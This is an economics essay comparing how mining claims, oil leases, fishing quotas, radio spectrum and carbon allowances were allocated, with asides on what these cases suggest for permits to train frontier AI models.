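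Gary Libecap's 1978 study of Nevada mineral law shows how mining rules developed where the ore was deep and very valuable. Before miners struck the Comstock Lode, a great body of silver and gold, in 1859, the few people working nearby relied on informal understandings. Insecure claims were tolerable when a miner could abandon one and start another the same afternoon, but mine owners could not raise money for pumps and thousand-foot shafts while someone else might own the vein. As the ore became more valuable, they sought more exact rules on boundaries and title, first from the camps and later from the legislature and the courts. Libecap found that the law became more precise as the value of output rose, with most of the change coming in the early years.

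The discoverers had mostly gone by then. Patrick McLaughlin, one of the two miners who made the strike, sold his share for $3,500, and Henry Comstock, who had talked his way into the claim, sold his for about $11,000. Within a few years, companies whose shares traded in San Francisco owned the main mines. This is partly how the system is supposed to work, as Allen's point about resale implies. But whoever buys a claim before anyone knows what it holds may end up with nearly all its value.

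The option of full title widened the gap. In 1994 a court order required Bruce Babbitt, the interior secretary, to sell nearly 2,000 acres of Nevada to the mining company American Barrick for $9,765. The land held gold worth an estimated $10 billion. The price bore no relation to the land's value, though the public's loss was less than $10 billion because the company had invested heavily in finding and developing the gold. Congress halted new applications for title a few months later.

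### Was free entry worth it?

Supporters of free entry, a system in which anyone may stake a claim without asking permission, argue that it suits unexplored ground because so little is known about it. Thousands of prospectors can each follow a hunch without having to persuade an official that it is a good one. Such ground comes close to Haddock's exception for things that nobody can yet describe to bidders. Free entry also rewards discovery, which matters because once someone makes a strike, everyone nearby knows where to dig. Mexican law addressed this by giving three claims to whoever discovered a vein in a new district, and ten of the early California codes also gave discoverers a bonus.

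Clay and Wright think the long-run results were good. They note that parts of the history fit the expectation that open access would produce waste through haste and overinvestment, but they are more impressed by the innovation that followed. Miners spread from California to Nevada, Colorado, Idaho and Montana, national gold production had passed its gold-rush peak by the 1890s, and the country built the world's leading mining industry.

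It is hard to say how much of this was due to free entry. From 1867 the federal government paid for geological surveys of the West that published the location of deposits and the best methods of treating ore, and the US Geological Survey, founded in 1879, trained many of the industry's young experts. Immigrants brought skills from Cornwall, Chile and elsewhere. A country with leases and the same public science might have done as well, provided it could collect the rent, which the federal government had failed to do at Galena.

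The case against free entry has become stronger as those conditions have changed. A modern government can keep a register and collect a royalty. Geologists now know far more about where deposits are likely to be, so there is less reason to reward discovery with the whole deposit. Free entry also gives the claimant a right before anyone has consulted the people who already use the land. Nineteenth-century governments mostly ignored the Indigenous peoples whose land it was, but Canadian courts no longer allow that.

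### British Columbia adds consultation

British Columbia's Mineral Tenure Act went further than United States law by letting a "free miner" with an inexpensive certificate claim minerals on provincial land through a website, without visiting the land or discovering anything. The province registered claims automatically and did not consult Indigenous peoples first, as Mondaq's *UNDRIP Becomes Enforceable Law in BC* explains. The Gitxaala Nation and the Ehattesaht First Nation challenged this in court.

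In 2023 Justice Alan Ross of the province's Supreme Court ruled that granting claims this way breached the Crown's constitutional duty to consult. According to the Canadian Mining Journal's *Ruling tests balance between Indigenous reconciliation and economic development in B.C*, he gave the government 18 months to design a new process, and it introduced one in March 2025. The province now consults First Nations before it grants a claim. Prospectors can still choose their own ground, but they need permission before they gain any right to it, so the system combines first possession with permits.

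Ross rejected the two nations' other argument, which relied on the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples Act (DRIPA), a 2019 provincial law. In December 2025 the Court of Appeal disagreed, holding by two votes to one that DRIPA brings the United Nations declaration on Indigenous rights into provincial law and that the old claims system was inconsistent with the declaration. Blakes' *B.C. Court of Appeal Rules Previous “Free Entry” Mineral Tenure Regime Inconsistent* notes that the decision left existing claims and the new consultation process in place. By June 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada had agreed to hear the province's appeal, according to Bennett Jones' *Supreme Court to Hear Landmark Case Involving Mineral Rights and Licensing Regimes* (2026).

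Claims granted under the old rules are already expensive to undo. Fenton (2026), in *1,618 mineral tenures staked in B.C. Indigenous protected areas*, counted the claims that British Columbia had approved since 2019 inside areas that First Nations had declared or proposed for protection. Buying them all out could cost half a billion dollars, or roughly $300,000 each, and nobody has settled who would pay. The Lower Similkameen Indian Band, for example, announced in 2022 that it meant to protect about 150,000 hectares near Keremeos, and claims approved since then cover about a quarter of the area. Some holders may want to mine and others may hope for compensation. Either way, announcing that land may soon close gives people a reason to stake it first, unless the government stops taking claims at the same time. Powless (2026), in *B.C. extends pause on new mineral claims in northern regions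 to 2027*, reports that the province has done this in parts of northern British Columbia, where it will register no new claims before January 31, 2027, while it finishes land-use plans with the Tahltan, Taku River Tlingit and Kaska First Nations.

The Conservatives won a majority in the October 2026 election, as Weichel reported in *B.C. Conservatives win majority government, CTV News declares* (2026), and they plan to repeal DRIPA in the spring legislative session. On December 2 the new attorney general, Caroline Elliott, said the province had asked the Supreme Court of Canada to wait until after that session, because repeal would leave the court little or nothing to decide. Fraser Valley News Network's *BC Attorney General Asks Supreme Court of Canada to Hold Off* (2026) also quotes her as saying that repeal would not change the province's constitutional obligations to Indigenous peoples.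 The 2023 ruling on consultation rested on those obligations, not DRIPA, so repeal alone would not bring back automatic claims.

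## Did leases and quotas stop the race?

Congress ended the staking of federal oil land with the Mineral Leasing Act of 1920. A company no longer had to finish a well to secure its right, because the Interior Department could grant it exclusive permission before it drilled. A prospector could get a two-year permit to search up to 2,560 acres of unproven land. A permit holder who found oil could lease a quarter of that area at a low royalty and had the first right to lease the rest at a higher one. In known fields, companies bid for leases.

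Under the act, a permit holder could drill without fearing that a rival would finish first and take the land. When several people wanted the same unproven tract, officials generally accepted the earliest application, and later they held lotteries. But oil can move underground from one tract to another, so leaseholders still competed for it.

### The race to pump

Under the rule of capture, oil belongs to whoever brings it up through a well on their own tract, even if it flowed in from under a neighbor's land. Suppose two companies hold leases over one reservoir. If both pump slowly, they recover 100 barrels and get 50 each. If one pumps fast while the other pumps slowly, the fast one gets 60 and the slow one 20. If both pump fast, they get 30 each. Each company gets more oil by pumping fast, whatever its neighbor does, so both pump fast and leave in the ground 40 barrels that slow pumping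 would have recovered.

In an oil reservoir, natural pressure pushes the oil toward the wells, and in many fields dissolved gas helps keep it moving. Libecap and Wiggins (1985), in *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation*, explain that drilling too many wells and extracting oil too fast lets the pressure fall and the gas escape. The oil thickens, some of it is trapped permanently, and companies have to pump the rest at high cost. Pressure in the Kelly-Snyder field in Texas fell by 46 percent between 1947 and 1952, when many leaseholders were producing from it.

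Companies also drilled more wells than they needed. The American Petroleum Institute estimated that by 1937 they had spent more than $200 million on unnecessary wells in the East Texas field alone. State limits on output did not stop this. Regulators let owners of small leases drill more wells per acre than other owners, which allowed them to drain oil from neighboring land. Dense drilling in East Texas continued for another 40 years.

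Libecap and Wiggins also point out that in 1980 the United States had 88 percent of the world's active wells but 14 percent of its production. The average American well produced 16 barrels a day, and the average Saudi well 13,124. They attribute the gap to the failure to run fields jointly, but geology and the age of American fields must also explain a good deal of it.

### Running a field as one unit

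Oil companies have long known the remedy, unitization, in which everyone with rights in a reservoir hands production to a single operator and takes a share of the net revenue. The operator gains nothing by draining one lease before another, so it can use fewer wells and maintain the reservoir's pressure. Trade estimates from the 1940s suggested that early unitization could recover two to five times as much oil from some gas-driven fields as unrestrained pumping would.

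The companies mostly failed to agree, even though they had so much to gain. Libecap and Wiggins trace the failure to the way units divide revenue. The parties fix their shares when they sign and can't sensibly revise them later, because the operator plugs some wells and moves production to others, after which nobody can tell which lease a barrel would have come from. So each company has to be satisfied with its share at the outset, and that depends on what its lease is worth.

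By then the companies have usually been drilling for years, and each knows its own part of the reservoir better than the others do. Their engineers also interpret the same rock differently. In negotiations over the Prentice field in west Texas, estimates of porosity (how much of the rock is open space that could hold oil) differed by 60 to 100 percent, which helped to delay agreement for nine years. A company that thinks the public estimates undervalue its lease will wait for production figures to confirm its view. The others can't simply pay it to agree, since every company has a reason to claim that its private information is favorable. Small firms with one very productive lease were the most likely to hold out. A large firm with leases all over the field had less reason to, because anything it gained by delaying on one lease it would lose on most of the others.

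Partial agreement helped less than might be expected. Companies failed to unitize the whole Slaughter field in west Texas and ended up with 28 separate operating areas. To stop oil from crossing the boundaries between these areas, they drilled 427 water-injection wells that were not needed for production, at a total cost of about $156 million.

Governments tried different ways to bring the companies together.

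| Where | Rule for forming a unit | Share of output from fieldwide units, 1948 | 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (mostly federal land) | Majority vote, usually before anyone finds oil | 58% | 82% |
| Oklahoma | 63% can compel the rest, but only in developed fields | 9% | 38% |
| Texas | Unanimous, and only in developed fields | 0% | 20% |

On federal land, companies usually formed a unit within about six months of identifying a promising formation. At that stage nobody knew whose lease was best, so they could share costs and returns by acreage. Once they struck oil, the Bureau of Land Management marked out the proven area, and only leases inside it shared in the revenue. A company that thought the operator was neglecting its lease could drill there itself. If it found oil, it could join the proven area and recover a multiple of its costs. The government encouraged units by extending unitized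 leases for the life of the unit and exempting them from the limit on how much land a company could lease in one state. As landowner, it also collected royalties on any extra oil the unit recovered, which gave it a motive that regulators in Texas and Oklahoma lacked.

Libecap and Wiggins compared the three states from 1948 to 1975, controlling for average field size and the share of each state's oil already extracted. They estimated that, compared with Texas, federal policy raised the unitized share in 1975 by about 59 percentage points and Oklahoma's rule raised it by about 14. With only three states, the estimated effect of federal policy could reflect something else peculiar to Wyoming. The older federal fields are better evidence. Companies had drilled these before forming units, and although the same inducements applied, negotiations were slow and broke down much as they did in Texas.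 Negotiations over Salt Creek, the largest field in Wyoming, lasted from 1917 to 1939. The timing of the talks seems to have mattered more than the inducements. By the same reasoning, AI developers would find it easiest to agree on shares of a limited amount of training before they know who is ahead, and that moment has probably passed.

A unit does not remove every conflict. Libecap and Smith (1999), in *The Self-Enforcing Provisions of Oil and Gas Unit Operating Agreements*, describe disputes and lost rent at Prudhoe Bay in Alaska despite a unit agreement. Smith and Libecap (2001), in *Regulatory Remedies to the Common Pool*, examine fields that hold two different substances, such as oil and gas, and conclude that voluntary unitization may not cure the losses there. Mohan and Goorha, in *Competition and Unitization in Oil Extraction*, question whether units always do better than competing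 wells. They argue that no contract can provide for everything, and that once many parties can block a decision, a field may have too little activity instead of too much. They offer this as a reason companies hesitate to sign. The warning is fair for badly drafted agreements, but it would be hard to defend the 427 wells at Slaughter with it.

### Promised wells and cash bids

A government that leases undrilled ground also chooses what applicants compete on. Off the US coast, companies have submitted sealed cash bids since the 1950s, and the highest bidder normally gets the tract. When Britain began licensing its part of the North Sea in 1964, it asked for modest initial payments and let officials choose among applicants, largely by their work programs, which were promises to conduct surveys and drill wells.

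Suppose companies expect a block to be worth 100 before exploration costs, and two wells at 20 each are enough to test it. In a cash auction, they would bid up to 60, and the winner would drill two wells. If the block went to the longest work program instead, companies might promise as many as five wells. The 60 that would have gone to the treasury would then pay for three extra wells. This dissipates the rent as the race across the prairie did, except that companies compete by promising wells.

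The waste may be only partial. British officials did not have to choose the longest program, and an extra well may tell the neighbors and the government something useful about the geology. A work program also guarantees some exploration, whereas a company that has paid cash may leave its tract unexplored. But officials have to judge which programs are sensible, and cash bids are much easier to compare. When Britain tried an auction in 1971, it raised about £37 million from 15 blocks, more than half of it from a single bid. This gives some idea of the value companies had been receiving in exchange for promises to explore.

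Both countries also had to deal with holders who did nothing. The early British licenses required companies to give up half of the area after six years, a condition known as relinquishment. The company chose which half to return, so it had a reason to explore the whole block before then, and another company could then try the returned half. An idle holder could still keep the most promising part, but rising rents give it a reason to give up that part too. Suppose keeping a rival off a tract is worth 50 a year to a company. A flat rent of 5 a year will never dislodge it, for the same reason that a flat fee does not dislodge a large mining company. If the rent starts at 5 and rises by 10 a year, it reaches 55 in the sixth year, and the company will want to leave.

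American offshore leases rely more on a deadline. The lease ends after a first term, usually five to ten years, unless the company is producing or at least drilling by then. Any such rule brings back some of the haste that leasing was supposed to remove, since a company with a good reason to wait, such as a low oil price, may drill just to keep its lease. But the company knew the deadline when it signed, so it can plan the work without having to guess when a rival will move.

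### Shorter seasons, bigger boats

Early on, fisheries managers usually had reasonable control over the total catch but almost none over how people competed for it. In the Alaska halibut fishery, they set a yearly limit and closed the season when the fleet reached it. The season lasted about 125 days in 1975 and about 25 in 1980 (Kotlarov, 2018, *Development and Evolution of the Alaska Halibut and Sablefish Fisheries*). By the late 1980s, thousands of boats were fishing in openings of two or three days, known as derbies.

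Each closure made the next season worse. With less time to fish, crews needed more gear and faster boats to catch the same amount. Once enough crews had them, the fleet reached the limit even sooner. Halibut fishing also took little special skill, and almost anyone with an open skiff could buy longline gear and join. By the mid-1980s there were about 3,500 halibut boats. Crews went out in bad weather, abandoned gear that went on killing fish, and landed so much at once that processors had to freeze it.

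The regional fishery council then voted to limit the number of boats with a three-year freeze on new entrants, which the government published as a proposal in 1983. The Office of Management and Budget objected that a freeze would not by itself end the race, and the secretary of commerce rejected the proposal.

Later experience elsewhere supports the objection. *A Safer Catch?* (Pfeiffer, Petesch and Vasan, 2022) describes how holders of limited licenses quickly put more capital and power into their boats, which economists call capital stuffing. When managers restricted length, tonnage or horsepower, owners spent on something else, and managers extended the rules to gear, electronics and crew size. On the West Coast, managers issued about 240 sablefish permits in 1994, but the main season still lasted only 5 to 10 days a year from 1995 to 2000. Alaska's crab fisheries began a license program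 with restrictions on vessel length in 2000, but the red king crab season lasted only four days in both 2001 and 2004.

The number of these permits was capped, but the cap didn't slow anyone down because a license let its holder fish without guaranteeing any particular amount of crab. A cap on the number of AI training licenses would have the same flaw if each holder could train as large a model as it liked, as soon as it liked.

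### Giving each boat its own share

Individual fishing quotas, also called catch shares, divide the total catch before the season opens. In the Alaska program, which began in 1995, a holder's allowance is their share of an area's quota multiplied by that year's catch limit. Someone with 1 percent of the quota can land 500,000 pounds when the limit is 50 million, and 400,000 when it falls to 40 million. Nobody else can catch those pounds first, so the holder can wait for calm weather or a good price.

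The first halibut season under quotas ran from March 15 to November 15, 1995, or 245 days, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Season Dates for Fishing under the Individual Fishing Quota (IFQ) Program* (2024). The 2026 season runs from March 26 to December 7 (NOAA Fisheries, 2026). Kotlarov reports that lost and abandoned gear killed an average of 1.8 million pounds of halibut a year in the decade before the program and about a tenth as much afterward. Deaths at sea also fell significantly in the program's first six years. Fishing remained dangerous, with 15 deaths in the halibut and sablefish fleets between 2001 and 2015.

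A longer legal season does not prove that people fish more slowly, and halibut could be an unusually favorable case. Anna Birkenbach, David Kaczan and Martin Smith tested the idea more widely in a 2017 study in *Nature*. They matched each of 39 American fisheries that had adopted catch shares with a similar one that had not done so at the time. They then compared how the spread of landings over the year changed in each pair, and averaged the differences. This filters out changes, such as a shift in demand, that affect both fisheries. *Do Catch Shares Increase Prices?*, a later paper by Birkenbach, Kaczan and colleagues, explains that distance and entry limits kept most boats from moving between the paired fisheries. Such movement would have distorted the comparison.

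Birkenbach reports in *New evidence that catch shares slow the "race to fish"* that fishers under catch shares took, on average, about one extra month to land 80 percent of the catch. That change is modest compared with halibut's. Some of the 39 fisheries had never had a serious derby, or already had rules that spread out their catch. The sample also left out Alaska's crab fisheries, which had some of the shortest seasons in the country, because only annual data were available for them. The average is therefore a poor guide to the effect of quotas in fisheries where the race is worst.

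In a handful of cases the season became shorter, which Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith describe as surprising in *Slowing the race to fish*. These cases tended to involve cheaper fish caught by boats that also had quota for a more valuable species. A crew might catch the cheaper fish quickly to leave time to fish more carefully for the valuable one.

### Did crews take fewer risks?

Pfeiffer and colleagues examined whether racing made fishing more dangerous, which matters more for AI than the length of a season. They measured how often boats set out in high winds, because severe weather contributed to 61 percent of fatal vessel accidents in the United States from 2000 to 2009. They studied eight fisheries before and after individual quotas were introduced and, where they could, compared each with a similar fishery that had kept its old rules. The table combines the two Gulf of Mexico reef fisheries,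 whose boats overlap, but gives the season and fleet for red snapper only.

| Fishery | Days open, before and after | Boats, before and after | Rate of trips in high winds |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Coast sablefish | 8, 214 | 152, 91 | Down about 40% |
| Alaska snow and tanner crab | 16, 229 | 188, 72 | Down by roughly half |
| Gulf of Mexico reef fish | 99, 365 | 240, 232 | Down about 35% |
| Atlantic scallops (smaller boats) | 365, 365 | 285, 128 | Down about 24% |
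| Alaska red king crab | 4.5, 93 | 243, 70 | No clear change |
| West Coast Pacific whiting | 161, 199 | 34, 23 | No clear change |
| West Coast groundfish trawl | 365, 365 | 114, 77 | Up more than 50% |

The crab results are before-and-after comparisons, because no suitable control fishery existed. The Gulf and groundfish results are also less reliable than the others, because those fleets may already have been following different trends from their controls.

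The clearest evidence comes from sablefish. Congress had banned new individual quota programs in 1996, so the next year managers gave every boat a catch limit but kept the main season too short for the fleet to reach it, and crews kept racing. Later in the year, the same boats received small individual quotas for the remaining catch, with plenty of time to fill them. The rate of high-wind trips was about 70 percent lower in these second seasons. Because the same boats fished in both seasons, the change in rules explains the drop much better than any change in the people, although most boats had only enough quota for a trip or two and so could more easily wait for good weather.

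Crews in the scallop fishery seem to have become more willing to set out in high winds under a fleet-wide cap alone, and much less willing under individual quotas. Pfeiffer and colleagues estimated the expected revenue needed to get a crew to go out in such conditions. Under open access it was about $2,300. For the next two years, managers set quarterly catch limits for the whole fleet and closed the fishery when it reached them, and the figure dropped to about $1,500. Under individual quotas it rose to about $6,000. The drop under the fleet-wide limits was small, and many boats left the fishery at the same time, but its direction matches what Haddock's analysis of a fixed total would predict.

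### Where the racing went

In the exceptions, quotas secured each boat's share of the catch, but boats still had limited time to fish. King crab boats still had only about three months, and their owners wanted to finish before turning to snow crab. Many whiting boats had to leave for Alaska in time for the pollock season.

The groundfish fishery had no derby before individual quotas, because catch limits for each two-month period spread fishing over the whole year. In effect, those limits made boats spend more days at sea than they needed. Most of these boats also fished for Dungeness crab, shrimp or salmon, which had no individual quotas. Once quotas secured their share of groundfish, crews could first fish for the species that others might take, then catch their groundfish in fewer days. Pfeiffer and colleagues offer this as one likely reason for the extra trips in high winds, along with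 the efficiency gained by dropping the old limits. If they are right, the groundfish quotas left crews freer to race for other species.

Oil leases and fishing permits both suggest that a permit stops a race only if it secures the thing people are racing for. An oil lease secured the land but not the oil beneath it, so companies raced to extract the oil. Owners with fishing licenses had the right to fish but no guaranteed share of the catch, so they raced with bigger engines. Individual quotas did secure each holder's share, and most of the racing stopped without the government dictating how people fished.

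It is less clear that a guaranteed share could do as much to stop a race in AI. A halibut is worth nearly the same to a crew whether other crews land theirs earlier or later. A developer with a guaranteed allowance of training compute might still lose customers, staff and investors to a rival that used its own allowance sooner. If developers are competing to be first, an allowance limits how much compute each can use but doesn't remove the incentive to race.

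Racing can also start before permits exist. In Alaska, fishers expected free quotas based on past catches, and some kept fishing for halibut at a loss to build a record. New England's small-boat scallop fleet grew from 240 vessels in 2002 to nearly 600 in 2006 as owners tried to qualify for an expected program. The council there had anticipated this and set a control date, which kept most of the boats that entered between 2004 and 2007 from receiving any quota.

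## Who gets in when permits are handed out?

The New England owners who sent more scallop boats to sea were trying to qualify for quotas that did not exist yet. People respond to the rule they expect officials to use in choosing permit holders, so the choice of rule affects who enters an industry and how much effort they waste getting in.

| Method | Who gets in | Speculation | Where effort goes to waste |
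|---|---|---|---|
| First come | Whoever arrives first | Common, unless holders must use the right | Racing |
| Selection by officials | Whoever persuades the officials | Limited, if officials check plans | Applications, hearings, lobbying |
| Lottery | The lucky, then whoever buys from them | Heavy | Mass applications |
| Auction | Whoever can pay most | Lower, since the price absorbs most of the resale profit | Lobbying over the rules |
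| Grandfathering | Existing users, then whoever buys from them | Holders can sell what they got free | Extra use before the base year |

American radio spectrum is the best comparison, because the government has tried most of these methods for allocating it. Two stations using the same frequency in the same area interfere with each other, so someone has to decide who may transmit.

### Early radio and the first hearings

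The first American broadcasters gained their rights by going on the air. After commercial broadcasting began in Pittsburgh in November 1920, the secretary of commerce licensed everyone who applied and restricted only their frequencies, locations and hours. Stations bought and sold licenses, and courts began to protect established stations from interference. In April 1926, a federal court found that the secretary had no power to impose the restrictions. Almost 200 new stations went on the air over the following months, often on frequencies others were already using.

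Under the original first-possession rule for radio, almost anyone who built a transmitter could get a frequency, but they had to use it to keep it. Bazelon, Beider and Moore, in *Where Do We Go From Here?*, a 1997 study for the Congressional Budget Office, describe the result as chaos. But the chaos came after the government lost its power to enforce anyone's priority, so it is weak evidence against first possession itself. Hazlett (1998), in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*, cites research, including Lueck's, suggesting that the original rule was the best way to establish rights at the time.

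Congress replaced this system in 1927 with comparative hearings. When several applicants wanted the same license, officials heard their arguments and chose the one that would best serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity." The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) took over the job in 1934. Hearings could screen out people who had no plans to broadcast, but they worked badly when several applicants were qualified. Critics quoted by Bazelon and colleagues said the commission then based its choice on trivial differences or political favoritism.

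Hearings were also slow and expensive. When the FCC offered cellular telephone licenses in the 30 largest markets in 1982, it received about 200 applications, many more than 1,000 pages long. In all, it had to award two licenses in each of 734 markets.

Economists had been suggesting an alternative to hearings for decades. Ronald Coase proposed selling spectrum rights in 1959, and the FCC's first question to him was whether it was all a big joke. Hazlett argues that regulators and politicians had a reason to keep hearings, because the Constitution limited how far they could regulate programs directly, but a broadcaster given a valuable license for free had good reason to accept obligations in return. The FCC still used hearings for radio and television licenses after Congress had approved other methods for telephones.

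### When officials ask whether a newcomer is needed

The airline industry is the best-known case of officials closing a market through approvals. A 1938 law required companies to obtain a certificate from what became the Civil Aeronautics Board before flying passengers between states. Sixteen established airlines received theirs through grandfathering. The law set no limit on the number of certificates, but a newcomer had to show both that it was fit to fly and that the public needed the new service, and existing airlines could dispute that need at the hearing.

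A Senate subcommittee chaired by Edward Kennedy reported in 1975 that the board had received 79 applications to enter scheduled domestic service between 1950 and 1974 and had granted none. The board let in smaller carriers for local routes, but it never admitted a new trunk airline (a major carrier on the main routes). Mergers had cut the original 16 trunk airlines to 10. World Airways applied in 1967 to fly coast to coast at low fares. The board took no action for more than six years, then dismissed the application because its evidence was out of date.

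Airlines that stayed within one state did not need the board's approval. One of them, Pacific Southwest Airlines, charged about half as much between Los Angeles and San Francisco as airlines regulated by the board charged on eastern routes of similar length. The certificate holders competed by adding flights instead of cutting prices, so their planes flew about half empty and the high fares did not make the airlines especially rich. Congress voted in 1978 to phase out the board's control of entry.

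This can happen even when officials are honest, because existing companies attend every hearing and know exactly what they stand to lose, while the people who would have flown with a new airline do not know that they would have. Bazelon and colleagues add that officials seldom have enough information to identify the best use of a resource, and that valuable licenses attract lobbying and insider dealing.

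The test of public need did much more to close the airline market than the fitness test did. A qualification license for AI training could likewise turn into a capped permit if the law let officials ask whether the country needed another frontier developer. Letting them judge only the applicant's own security and testing would be safer.

### Drawing lots

Congress authorized lotteries in the early 1980s so that the FCC would not have to hold hearings to award licenses. The reasoning was that any applicant who met minimum standards was acceptable, because the winner could sell the license to someone better. From 1984 to 1989, the FCC assigned 1,408 cellular licenses by lottery.

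The Federal Communications Commission received nearly 400,000 applications for the cellular licenses it awarded by lottery, or about 280 for each license. Each citizen could enter once per market, and applicants were supposed to show that they could finance and build a telephone network. Firms known as application mills sold them ready-made engineering plans and financial documents for this purpose. According to New America's *The Art of Spectrum Lobbying* (2007), the speculators included dentists, lawyers and accountants, many of whom formed partnerships that entered hundreds of drawings. One partnership won the license for Cape Cod in December 1989 and sold it to Southwestern Bell the following year for about $41 million.

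Free lotteries waste money for much the same reason land rushes do. If a license is worth $10 million and an application costs $2,000 to prepare, it pays to enter as long as there are fewer than 5,000 entries. With 5,000 entries, the applicants have together spent the whole value of the license on paperwork. Hazlett puts the waste in the cellular lotteries at $500 million to $1 billion, or $1,250 to $2,500 per application. The treasury lost several times as much by giving the licenses away, so a good part of their value still went to the winners as windfalls.

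Resale didn't fix the allocation quickly, either. Weyl and Zhang (2021) note in *Depreciating Licenses* that many winners never intended to build anything and held their licenses for years before selling. The lotteries let almost anyone own a license but did much less to open the telephone business, since the eventual buyers were often large companies.

The Interior Department had already had a similar experience with oil. From 1960 to 1987 it held drawings for federal leases that earlier holders had given up, and people with no connection to the industry entered by mail, often through services that promised to pick good tracts. An entry cost $10 for most of that time and $75 from 1982. The higher fee improved the system by discouraging casual entries and sending the treasury money that entrants might otherwise have spent on more applications. A lottery with a high enough entry fee raises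 nearly as much as a sale, but it still gives the lease to someone chosen at random.

### Auctions from 1994

In 1993, Congress let the FCC auction licenses, partly to reduce the budget deficit. The first auction opened on July 25, 1994, and sold ten national paging licenses for $617 million in 47 rounds over five days. By April 1996, winning bids totaled more than $20 billion.

The FCC kept bidding open on every license in a sale until nobody would raise a bid on any of them. A company that wanted to build a regional network could therefore see the price of each license before committing to the rest. If the FCC had sold the licenses one after another, the company might have bought the Dallas license and then been outbid for the Houston one.

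According to the FCC (1999), hearings had taken an average of 720 days, lotteries 412 and auctions 233. These averages cover different services in different decades, so the comparison is rough. They also leave out most of the preparation, since the FCC says in the same document that it normally took one and a half to two years to get from first proposing rules to depositing the money. Still, much of the time was saved because having to pay for a license discouraged people who had entered lotteries only to resell.

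Revenue is a poor measure of an auction's success. Economists have estimated that callers gained at least ten times as much each year from the 1980s cellular licenses as the companies earned in profit. A government that delayed a sale or sold fewer licenses to get a higher price could easily cost the public more than it raised. An incumbent's bid may also include what it would pay to keep out a competitor.

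The number of licenses did at least as much to help new companies enter mobile telephony in the 1990s as the FCC's method of choosing who held them. The original cellular plan allowed only two companies in each market, so auctioning those licenses would have raised money without adding competitors. New spectrum allocations made room for several more companies, and by 1999 areas with more than three-quarters of the population had at least five competing mobile companies. The average monthly bill fell from $61 in 1993 to $39 in 1998.

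### Free permits for existing users

Governments often choose grandfathering because existing users would otherwise block a limit. The European Union's carbon market is the largest early example. From 2005 to 2007, member states gave away at least 95 percent of the allowances, mostly to existing plants based on their past emissions. Each allowance covered one ton of carbon dioxide, and companies could sell any they didn't use.

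Electricity companies made large windfall gains from free allowances. Suppose an allowance sells for €20 and a coal plant emits one ton for each megawatt-hour of power. If the company uses a free allowance, it gives up the €20 it could have sold it for, so it won't run the plant unless the price of electricity also covers that €20. Customers then pay up to €20 more per megawatt-hour, even though the company got the allowance free. Studies of Germany and the Netherlands found that generators passed on 60 to 100 percent of the allowance price, and consultants estimated that British generators gained about £800 million a year.

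Auctioning the allowances would have raised electricity prices just as much, since the plant would still have had to cover the €20. But governments would have received the money. Since 2013, the EU has made most generators buy their allowances.

Grandfathering can also make companies do more of what the government wants to limit. Costello and Grainger (2022), in *Grandfathering with Anticipation*, point out that the EU announced its plan in 2001 and based allocations on emissions from 2001 to 2004. Suppose a factory's yearly allocation equals its average emissions over those four years. One extra ton emitted during that period earns the factory a quarter of an allowance in each of the following three years. At €20 per allowance, that is worth €15, so the factory gains from extra production that loses less than €15 per ton emitted. This incentive existed even though nobody knew the future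 price in 2001, but it is hard to establish how many companies acted on it.

The usual remedy is to base allocations on years before anyone knew about the plan. Nash (2009), in *Allocation and Uncertainty*, calls this retrospective allocation and compares it to judging a race that the runners did not know they were in. But once several governments have backdated their base years, companies in other industries start building up a record early or lobby for the years that suit them. Nash concludes that the method would keep working only if governments kept changing their criteria unpredictably.

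Costello and Grainger are more pessimistic. They think almost all users of unregulated resources now know that permits might come, and that governments often lack records from before the announcement. They used satellite tracking data to simulate a permit market for 4,898 companies fishing the high seas. In the simulation, companies that expected grandfathering depleted the fish more than if nobody had expected regulation. AI developers who expected training permits based on past compute would have a similar reason to train more beforehand.

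A proposal called "reverse-grandfathering" would still give permits away, but would give more to companies that used less of the resource. In a simulation, this rebuilds fish stocks before the permit market opens. EPIC, an energy institute at the University of Chicago, acknowledges in its summary of the work that the rule raises problems about entry and participation. One difficulty is that people who have never fished can claim to have shown the most restraint.

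### The case for rewarding those who came first

Anderson, Arnason and Libecap (2010), in *Efficiency Advantages of Grandfathering in Rights-Based Fisheries Management*, defend grandfathering, or giving permits to existing users. They argue that much of the rent exists only because fishers found the stocks, developed better methods and built up markets, and that people will invest less in such work if the government takes the proceeds. They are responding to economists who favor auctions because they see rent as a gift of nature, which the government can take without affecting how well anyone uses the resource.

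They identify three advantages of leaving the rent with existing fishers. It increases the return on new ideas. It provides cash for risky projects that banks are reluctant to finance, which matters most to small companies with only one line of business. It also helps a known group of rights holders cooperate on things like research and marketing, because newcomers cannot enter freely and compete away the benefit. They knew of only four cases in which fishing quotas had been auctioned, and Russia and Estonia had abandoned their auctions as unsatisfactory.

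The argument about cash is persuasive for small fishing companies. The argument about incentives is weaker against a single auction of a permanent right, because the buyer keeps any later gain that bidders did not foresee. It is stronger against repeated auctions, which can take away the gain from each improvement as it appears. Anderson and colleagues themselves say that repeated auctions do more damage.

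Their defense also depends on permit holders having created the permits' value. Some fishers did, but European power companies did not create the atmosphere's capacity to absorb carbon. Leading AI developers would fall somewhere in between. They built the technology that makes training worthwhile, but the government would make training permits scarce by capping them.

### Making room for newcomers

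A government can reserve some permits for companies that are not yet in the market. Britain had four mobile operators when it auctioned five licenses for third-generation mobile phones in 2000, and it reserved the largest license for a newcomer. Thirteen companies bid, and the sale raised £22.5 billion. The winner of the reserved license, backed by Hutchison, launched the network now called Three. A few months later the Netherlands offered five licenses in a market that already had five operators. Few outsiders thought they could win, and the auction raised about a quarter as much per resident as Britain's. Paul Klemperer, an economist who helped design the British auction, blames the Dutch result mainly on the failure to attract entrants.

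Reserved permits don't guarantee lasting competition. Canada set aside about two-fifths of the spectrum in a 2008 auction for new companies and barred them from selling it to the large carriers for five years. One of the new companies, Mobilicity, ran out of money and was bought in 2015, after the ban expired, by Rogers, a large carrier. But Vidéotron, a cable company that already had customers and cash, used its licenses to become a lasting competitor.

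The American experience with small businesses was worse. Congress told the FCC in 1993 to ensure that small companies, rural telephone companies and businesses owned by women or minorities had a chance to win licenses. The commission reserved 493 mobile licenses, known as the C block, for small companies. It gave them discounts on their bids, called bidding credits, and let winners pay over ten years at low interest, with no repayment of principal for the first six.

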